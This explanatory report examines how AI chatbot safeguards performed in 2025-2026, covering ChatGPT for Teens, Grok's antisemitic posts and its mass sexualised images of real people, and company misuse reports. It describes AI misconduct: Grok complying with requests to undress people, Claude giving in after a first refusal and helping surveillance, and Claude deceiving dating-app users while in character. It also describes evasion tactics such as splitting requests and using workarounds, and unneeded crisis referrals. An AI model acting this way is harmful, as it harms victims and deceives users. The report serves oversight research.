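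In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and other features for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT shortly before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterwards. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, the institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

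Despite the rating, the institute found that ChatGPT generally did not help teenagers to hurt themselves. It did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in these tests, and it refused explicit sexual role play. Clinicians judged much of the content of its answers to be sound. The main problem was that it often failed to direct teenagers to help.

Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The institute counted how often the answers to those prompts included various kinds of help:

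| Help mentioned in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed about a quarter of the necessary referrals after the launch. It had missed nearly as many before, a difference of only about six prompts. Hotline referrals fell more overall, but the change varied by subject. They fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance abuse.

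Questions to the user also became much rarer. Before the launch, almost every answer to a prompt that called for a referral contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. The new answers were about half as long, which the institute considered an improvement in itself, but their wording was more difficult.

The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the teen settings may not have caused these differences. The institute also did not measure how often its raters agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. This funding makes a bias against OpenAI less likely but doesn't rule it out.

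The two sides also disagree about parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start to work only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and that most of the testing took place before then. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for longer. The test still shows that a parent who has just set up the feature may receive no alerts for several hours, but it is weaker evidence of how well alerts work on established accounts. In the institute's longer tests, four alerts arrived. The two before the launch took three hours and three days, and the two afterwards came within an hour.

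OpenAI also disputed the finding on referrals. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's claim that its larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying hotline information to under-18s more often during the test period. Both findings could be correct. The institute measured how often ChatGPT named a hotline in response to a fixed set of prompts that called for help. OpenAI's count covers real users, and it could rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT, if more of them discussed a crisis, or if ChatGPT displayed hotlines when nobody needed one. The institute found some evidence of unnecessary referrals. ChatGPT provided a crisis resource for 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the institute's experts judged that none of the 30 called for one. To settle the disagreement, OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers in crisis who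 saw a hotline, which would require identifying those teenagers reliably.

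## Grok in 2025 and 2026: a chatbot with weaker safeguards

OpenAI's figures compare one version of ChatGPT with another. Other chatbots can also be compared with Grok, for which Elon Musk's company xAI chose looser limits than its rivals. People use Grok through an app, a website and an account on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Anyone on X can mention the account in a post and get a public reply.

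In August 2025, xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that could generate adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms. Musk later wrote that Grok was supposed to allow nudity only for imaginary adults, and X's terms prohibited sexual content made without the subject's consent. But xAI seems to have assigned few people to enforce such limits. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports of internal documents, according to which the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025.

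### Antisemitic posts in July 2025

Grok's answers depend partly on instructions that the model receives before each conversation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI added a line to these instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok's account posted antisemitic replies and praised Adolf Hitler. At one point it called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

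xAI apologised later that week but blamed a different change. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, it said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. These made Grok echo other users' posts, including extremist ones. NDTV reported xAI's explanation that the update was active for 16 hours and did not involve the underlying language model. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

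xAI froze Grok's X account on the evening of 8 July, although people could still chat with Grok privately. The company then removed the old instructions and reworked the system, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

The timing fits xAI's account, since the worst posts came within a day of the second change and several days after the first. But both changes affected the instructions around the same time, and outsiders could not test them separately. If xAI is right, a few lines of text were enough to make the same trained model praise Hitler, so whatever safety training it had was easy to override. InstructGPT had shown a similar weakness when prompts asked for offensive text.

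### Sexualised images of real people

The second episode had far more identifiable victims. During December 2025, X users increasingly replied to other people's photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures. PPC Land (2026) dates the launch of Grok's image-editing feature to 29 December, but AI Forensics found that the requests had already been growing for weeks. The feature therefore probably made an existing form of abuse easier.

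On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

Researchers used several methods to estimate how many of these images were sexualised. For *Grok Unleashed*, an earlier AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) had a Google model classify 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, then reviewed a selection themselves. CCDH, the campaign group that had tested ChatGPT on self-harm, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of the account's output,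 as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Estimate | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
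| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or about 3 million sexualised images of women, men or children |

Sampling error in CCDH's total is small. If a random sample of $n$ images contains $k$ sexualised ones, and Grok posted $N$ images altogether, then the estimated total and its approximate 95% margin are

$$N\frac{k}{n}\;\pm\;1.96\,N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad p=\frac{k}{n}.$$

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, and puts the total number of images at about 4.6 million. These figures give an estimate of 3.0 million sexualised images, with a margin of error of only about 31,000 either way. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which gives an estimate of 23,338 with a margin of about 4,500.

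The definition of a sexualised image matters much more than the sampling. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It did not look at the original photos or the requests, or determine whether the person had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million images may therefore show people who were already wearing a bikini, or who asked for the picture themselves. CCDH was also already in a dispute with Musk, who had sued it in 2023 over its research on X. But the New York Times reached a total of the same order of magnitude with a narrower definition. Oh's count also works out at about 160,000 images a day, compared with 200,000 for the newspaper.

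Other evidence suggests that much of this was done to people without their consent. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were under another person's post. That figure covers all requests, at least a quarter of which were for images. Common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably private individuals or little known.

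About 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample seemed to show someone aged 18 or younger, and the youngest appeared to be under five. A manual check of these images found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. In several cases, a teenager had posted a photo and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a picture of herself as a ballerina. Men then asked in the comments for sexual or degrading versions, and Grok produced them.

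Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over images that Grok allegedly made from a photo of her in a hijab and a fur coat. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), her complaint alleges that some images removed the hijab, some showed her in lingerie, and others had a racial slur written on her forehead. She also says that when she reported the images, X at first hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. No court has ruled on these claims.

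### The restrictions and what still got through

Musk first responded publicly on 3 January by warning users that making illegal content with Grok would have the same consequences as uploading it. The warning did not change the image generator, and Fortune (2026) reported that on 6 January users could still use it to put women in transparent bikinis. On 7 January, *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), collected about 1,625 abusive requests in one hour. More than half used similar or repeated wording whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone, so a simple filter could have blocked them. CIR searched by keyword, so its sample does not show what share of all requests were abusive.

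On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues reported that this greatly reduced the number of images. But the standalone app still let people make images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children.

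X announced a more direct restriction on 14 January, saying it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half in late December to less than 10% on 13 and 14 January.

The paywall alone would not explain this change unless subscribers wanted different images from everyone else. Verified users generated 22% of images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. If they had kept making images at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, the number of images would have fallen by 78%, but the share showing people in minimal attire would have stayed at about 53%, assuming verified users had the same tastes. With the share at 10% or less, the number of such images would have fallen by more than 95%. These figures are illustrative because AI Forensics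 did not publish a total for the later period, but the lower share suggests that X had also changed what Grok would produce.

Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Older images also remained online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

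The restrictions had less effect outside the public account. A week after X's announcement, Desmarais (2026) reported that AI Forensics had analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters journalists, who gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented.

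Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had said that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical prompt.

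In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may predate the restrictions, but people were also openly sharing guides to bypassing them.

### Regulators and courts

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. Most other authorities moved more slowly, and the largest investigations were still open in late 2026.

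Offlimits, a Dutch centre that works against online abuse, asked a court in Amsterdam to stop Grok from making images that undress people without their consent. X and xAI replied that they had installed filters. The judge found no proof that the filters worked, since Offlimits had screenshots of images made after the filters were introduced (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

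On 26 March the court banned such images of Dutch residents and barred X from offering Grok while it could still make them. The penalty for each defendant is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026).

The UK media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. In February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and sexual images of children. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The regulator had not yet issued even provisional findings.

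On 26 January, the European Commission began its own investigation into whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December, when a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

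French police searched X's Paris offices in February as part of an investigation that also covers Holocaust denial by Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. The prosecutor then asked investigating judges to take over the case and place Musk and his companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

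Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok on 23 November, the first states to do so, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had by then taken over xAI. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards. Oregon also argues that it was unlawful to offer the tool without adequate safeguards.

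X's safety team replied that it prohibits such images and that users deliberately bypassed its protections. xAI had made a similar point in July by suing a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Some users did find workarounds, but in early January most did not need them. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, and the Reuters reporters succeeded even after saying that the person objected.

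### Grok as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control changes one condition while much else stays the same. Grok's image episode is closer to this than a benchmark is, because real users made the requests and X changed the rules on known dates. The result also needs less interpretation, because a sexualised picture posted under a woman's own photo is already harassment, whereas a judge of test answers has to guess whether somebody would use them to cause harm. Some users whom X blocked may have gone to other tools, though a separate tool would not have posted the picture under the woman's photo for them.

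Two comparisons help to isolate the effect of the safeguards. In mid-January, X's new restrictions applied to Grok's public account but not to its app or website, and the bikini images mostly stopped on the public account but not on the other two. Reuters tested Grok and its rivals using the same people and nearly the same prompts, so differences between the companies' users cannot explain why only Grok complied. The test was small, but Grok complied with 74 of 98 prompts and its rivals with none, a gap far too large to be chance. Together, these results are good evidence that ordinary safeguards can prevent a great deal of casual harassment.

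The Grok episodes are much weaker evidence about fine-tuning. X changed product rules and probably filters, and the July episode came from the chatbot's instructions. Nobody has published a comparison of Grok's image tools with and without safety training. Rival chatbots' refusals may have come from filters, training or both.

Falling demand could also explain part of the drop in images between the before and after counts. Musk's posts drew attention to the feature, which would have increased requests at first, and some users probably lost interest later. Nobody outside the company knows how many requests Grok received or what share it refused, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from lower demand.

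The scale of the abuse also depended on X. Grok could take a photo from a stranger's post and publish the altered version to the same audience, which a chatbot in a private window cannot do. CIR noted that ChatGPT and Google's image tool had been "far less visibly abused at scale", but abuse in private conversations is harder to see. X's users may also have been more inclined to make such requests, especially after its owner joined in. A rival with equally weak safeguards might have produced far fewer public images, so the millions of images on X are a poor estimate of how much abuse other companies' safeguards prevented.

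## Company reports on misuse: what was refused and what got through

Most misuse of chatbots happens in private conversations that only the company running the model can see, unlike Grok's pictures, which outsiders could count because Grok posted them in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on the misuse they discover. These reports describe real people, many of whom clearly meant to do harm, and sometimes include what the model refused to do. But the companies choose the cases, and outsiders can rarely check how a model responded.

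### How companies find and choose the cases

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an investigation can start with an automatic alert or a user complaint. It can also start with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that researchers who track Russia's Wagner mercenary group led the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and that OpenAI alerted it to one in Kenya. Investigators examine what the account did, look for linked accounts and search the internet for traces of the same operation. The company then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its detection and often shares them with other companies or the authorities.

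Google also sees some attacks from the victim's side, because its Mandiant business helps organisations respond to break-ins. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series from Google's threat intelligence group, draws on Mandiant's work as well as on activity in Google's Gemini models.

Companies publish only some cases of misuse, and those are unusual. Anthropic writes that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A user who gives up after one refusal gives a company much less to report than weeks of successful misuse, so published cases probably make safeguards look weaker than they are. Undetected misuse is missing from the reports, which makes safeguards look stronger.

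None of the companies estimates what share of the misuse on its service it detects, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to the total. Comparing companies' lists could help. If one company knows of $n_1$ operations, another knows of $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2/m$. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. With 40 operations on each list and four in common, about 400 operations would be using both services. The estimate would probably be too low, because companies exchange tips and a well-hidden operation may escape both of them. Some overlap does exist. In 2025, after Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI recognised the actor behind it as one that OpenAI had caught the year before.

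### OpenAI's refusals and the "gray zone"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. That is about two a month on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The number probably depends more on how many investigations OpenAI finished and published than on how much misuse occurred.

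OpenAI wrote that in the hacking cases its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". For example, ChatGPT refused when a Russian-speaking malware developer asked directly for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or a keylogger (which records what a victim types). But it wrote pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and OpenAI thinks the developer probably combined them into malware elsewhere. Other accounts, whose targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and correct their code.

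OpenAI says such requests fall into a "gray zone", along with requests to translate a text or build a website. Refusing them all would make ChatGPT much less useful to everyone else. The company therefore looks for suspicious patterns in an account's activity over time, which depends more on monitoring than on refusal training.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these hackers abilities they could not have got from public sources. This is reassuring about the answers ChatGPT gave, but it also raises doubts about how much the refusals achieved, since hackers can find keyloggers in public sources too. Hackers also benefit from saving time, even if they gain no new abilities. The Chinese-language group seemed to want to do its existing work faster, and ChatGPT evidently helped.

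OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for fraud. The estimate counts uses, which can differ greatly in their effects. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a suspicious message usually protects only themselves, while a scammer can use one set of messages on hundreds of targets. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used a group of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer's access, and was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The estimate also leaves out any scammers OpenAI failed to recognise.

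### The plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

The user already had a six-part plan that included spreading negative comments about Takaichi, sending politicians complaints from people posing as foreign residents, and stirring up anger over living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while.

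At the end of October, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. The report had five main themes and broadly followed the earlier plan, though it left out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. It had been spreading in small quantities since late October, along with memes about Takaichi. Hardly anyone saw them. By late November, no video on a YouTube channel that used the hashtag had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user wrote that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

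It is less clear what replaced ChatGPT. According to one of the user's monthly reports, local teams had tried two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. All three models can run on a user's own computers, where no AI company can monitor requests or close an account. No evidence connects them to the Takaichi plan, and the memes did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. People may also have finished the plan themselves, since the user described a staff of 300 in one province.

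The refusal withheld ChatGPT's help but did not stop the campaign. It probably doesn't explain the tiny audience either, because low engagement was normal for this unit. In another update, the user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. The refusal may have delayed the campaign by up to two weeks, but nobody outside the operation knows when it would otherwise have begun.

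ChatGPT refused to help plan one operation, but it edited status reports on others, which was the user's main use of it. The reports described a much larger effort to harass Chinese dissidents, including forged documents and a fake obituary. OpenAI learned most of what it knew about the campaigns from these reports, and it eventually banned the account.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and the unauthorised use of Claude's answers to train competing models. The biological cases are the most informative about safeguards because Anthropic explains what its classifiers blocked and what they were designed to allow.

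In May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator later arranged for other companies' more permissive models to handle biology requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Claude also helped edit the chikungunya team's later research papers.

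Another researcher spent several weeks working with Claude on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. This is the report's best example of a safeguard making the help less useful without stopping it, though it relies on Anthropic's own estimate.

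In the other three cases, Claude mostly did what the researchers asked. One customer of a reseller took about an hour to draft an entire grant application with Claude Opus 5 on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project aimed to weaken the virus, and the classifiers allowed it. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic says the classifiers allowed most of this by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons.

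Anthropic banned the accounts in these two toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported countries. It does not allege that any of the five groups meant to cause harm. The company said it could not tell whether the research was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The headline suggests more success than the cases support, since Claude gave substantial help in three of them before anyone intervened.

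Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is one of the few places where a company indicates how common worrying cases are among similar users, though it doesn't give an exact count of them.

### Partial refusals in other areas

Several of Anthropic's other investigations found that Claude refused the most blatant requests and helped with much of the rest:

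| Operation | What Claude or its filters refused | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants to draw security forces against them | Wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | Several requests, including one involving a document it identified as political defamation | Helped build a system to profile voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts |
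| Chinese recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas | Drafted recruitment messages and translated the replies |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Wrote surveillance software |
| Weapons group in northern Yemen | Many requests | Helped to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles |

In another case, Claude refused to produce a report for a Chinese surveillance programme but complied after further prompting, naming ten private citizens as targets for state "control". Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases and said it was using the findings in Claude's training.

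Sometimes Claude did not refuse. A Chinese company used it to play more than 4,700 fictional people on a network of dating apps that advertised real human matches. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. On its own, each conversation looked like ordinary role play rather than fraud. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users mentioned serious illness or distress. Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character in its answers.

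Bans came too late to prevent some of the damage. The Yemeni group had already test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account but could not shut the system down, because it runs on local computers with other models.

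### The 832 banned hackers

A larger set of cases allows some comparison over time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the hackers' techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. They recorded 13,873 actions and 482 techniques.

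Each account received a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflected the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflected how much the model and the tool could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 covered the actual or possible consequences. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

This looks like a dramatic change, but a share above a cut-off can rise sharply when typical scores rise only a little. Suppose the scores in each half-year followed a bell curve with a standard deviation $s$. The average would then have to rise by

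$$s\left[\Phi^{-1}(0.56)-\Phi^{-1}(0.33)\right]\approx 0.59\,s,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If $s$ were 10, a rise of about six points out of 100 would be enough. The real spread may have been different, but the example shows that hackers need not have become 1.7 times as dangerous for the share to grow by that factor.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. More capable models could also raise the scores, since the scoring includes what the model can contribute. That would be a real increase in risk, even if the hackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues picked the accounts for their level of detail, so the analysis cannot confirm their claim that the number of hackers using Claude was growing.

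The techniques provide some support for a real change. Requests for help with writing malware and phishing became less common, while requests related to finding accounts and extracting data on a victim's network became more common, with changes of about 6% to 12%. The typical account used 16 techniques in each half of the year.

Guru and colleagues also do not report what share of the users' requests Claude refused, and every account in their study belonged to someone Anthropic eventually caught. The rise in risk scores is therefore not evidence that Claude's refusals became weaker.

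### The rise in account bans

Anthropic's total number of bans is much larger and even harder to interpret. It was 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025), fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and rose to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it was 11.4 million, almost eight times the total for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

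Anthropic does not publish an explanation for the increase or a breakdown by type of account. The total includes people who broke its rules on harmful use, its commercial or consumer terms, or its ban on access from unsupported countries, so it could include someone in one of those countries who used Claude only for homework. Anthropic described the grounds for a ban the same way in the last two periods, so a change in the stated rules does not seem to explain the increase.

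Large pools of fake accounts are a more likely cause. Anthropic says resellers create thousands of them to provide access to Claude in unsupported countries and to collect its answers for training other models. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

But Anthropic's published cases mention only about 12,000 accounts, or 0.1% of the bans. These were nearly 5,000 in one pool that Alibaba used, 5,380 for Moonshot, more than 1,500 for Xiaomi and 273 for Zhipu, all Chinese AI developers. If fake accounts caused most of the increase, the great majority of them must have belonged to operations that Anthropic has not described. Growth in the number of ordinary users and stricter automatic detection could also have contributed.

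One person may also account for many bans. Someone in Bangladesh who ran a fake news operation used 29 Claude accounts, one after another. If Anthropic closes such accounts faster and the person opens new ones, bans increase even though the number of offenders stays the same.

Anthropic also banned some innocent users. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals, compared with about 4% in the second half of 2024. The rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it reviewed appeals more generously. Some wrongly banned users presumably never appealed.

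### From advice to action

Early misuse cases mostly involved a person asking a chatbot for text or code and then using it elsewhere. Newer models can also work as agents, which run commands and use other programs to complete a task. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, searched for weaknesses, broke into systems and moved through victims' networks. People set the goals and made some of the important decisions. Guru and colleagues gave the group behind the campaign the maximum risk score, although dozens of medium-risk hackers each used about as many techniques. The group stood out because Claude did so much of the work by itself.

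By September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had carried out or directed most of the cyber operations it described, and that every type of attacker it investigated had adopted this approach. In one attack, a criminal used a developer's stolen access token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The larger sample suggests that such attacks were still unusual. Of the 832 accounts, about 80% misused Claude Code, but only 54, or 6.5%, used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network. These figures come from a slightly earlier period, and agents may have become more common since. But Anthropic's preference for novel cases would also make the most autonomous attacks seem more common than they were.

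Google described a similar trend. The September edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) includes a case in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up AI services there at the victim's expense. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, reported that Google had disabled accounts involved in several such campaigns and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards.

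In November, Google wrote that attackers were increasingly using groups of AI agents. Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that some of these systems continuously examine software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack on computers that have not installed the update. Google called this the arrival of "autonomous attacks", though its definition of the new threat level still included at least one human operator. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the attackers were exploiting known problems faster and on a larger scale, without groundbreaking methods.

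Google's reports cover Gemini and other companies' tools, so more agentic attacks do not necessarily mean that Gemini refused less often. Attackers can also build agents on open-weight models.

When a chatbot refuses to give advice, the person can still do the work by hand, but an attacker who depends on an agent may be unable to continue if it refuses. However, an agent's work consists of many small steps that security staff also perform every day, such as listing the computers on a network. A model that assesses each step separately may not refuse any of them. Anthropic has responded with automatic blocks on its most capable models and a programme that gives verified security professionals more access.

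### What the companies stand to gain

When a company reports that it thwarted spies, it also advertises its vigilance and the power of its models. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that journalists repeat them without asking questions. Google has a more direct interest, since its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the November findings together with a product that defends against such attacks. Anthropic's section on competitors copying Claude also serves its business.

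Outside evidence confirms some of the operations. The FBI publicly warned about one of the scams OpenAI described, and Microsoft had reported on a Russian spying group's methods before Anthropic did. Journalists had exposed one surveillance company three years earlier. This makes it unlikely that the companies are inventing their cases. But these outsiders saw emails, websites and stolen data, not the conversations, so they could not confirm what the models refused.

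The reports also contain admissions of failure. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote surveillance software and that it gave in after first refusing a request from someone at a Chinese police academy. These details are more credible than general statements about robust safeguards because the company had little to gain from publishing them, though it still chose which failures to disclose.

### Slower attackers, or only careless ones

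One interpretation of these cases is that refusals made misuse slower and more laborious. The malware developer had to assemble separate pieces of code, and the bird flu researcher had to use a weak model. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, after the model's safeguards made the results worse. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought those were less protected. The switch suggests that Fable's safeguards hindered them, since attackers seldom bother to avoid safeguards that have no effect.

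None of the companies measured how much time or quality attackers lost because of refusals. That would require comparing similar people on the same task with and without refusals. Attackers may have lost little by using some of the less direct methods. A competent programmer often asks for code in pieces anyway, and the Malaysian election platform grew to about a thousand fake accounts despite Claude's repeated refusals.

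A less favourable interpretation is that refusals stopped only careless people. Anthropic's own analysis of the biological cases partly supports this, since the company writes that openly stating a harmful purpose is often a sign of limited skill. More experienced people hide their purpose, so a model trained to recognise harmful requests has less evidence that theirs are harmful.

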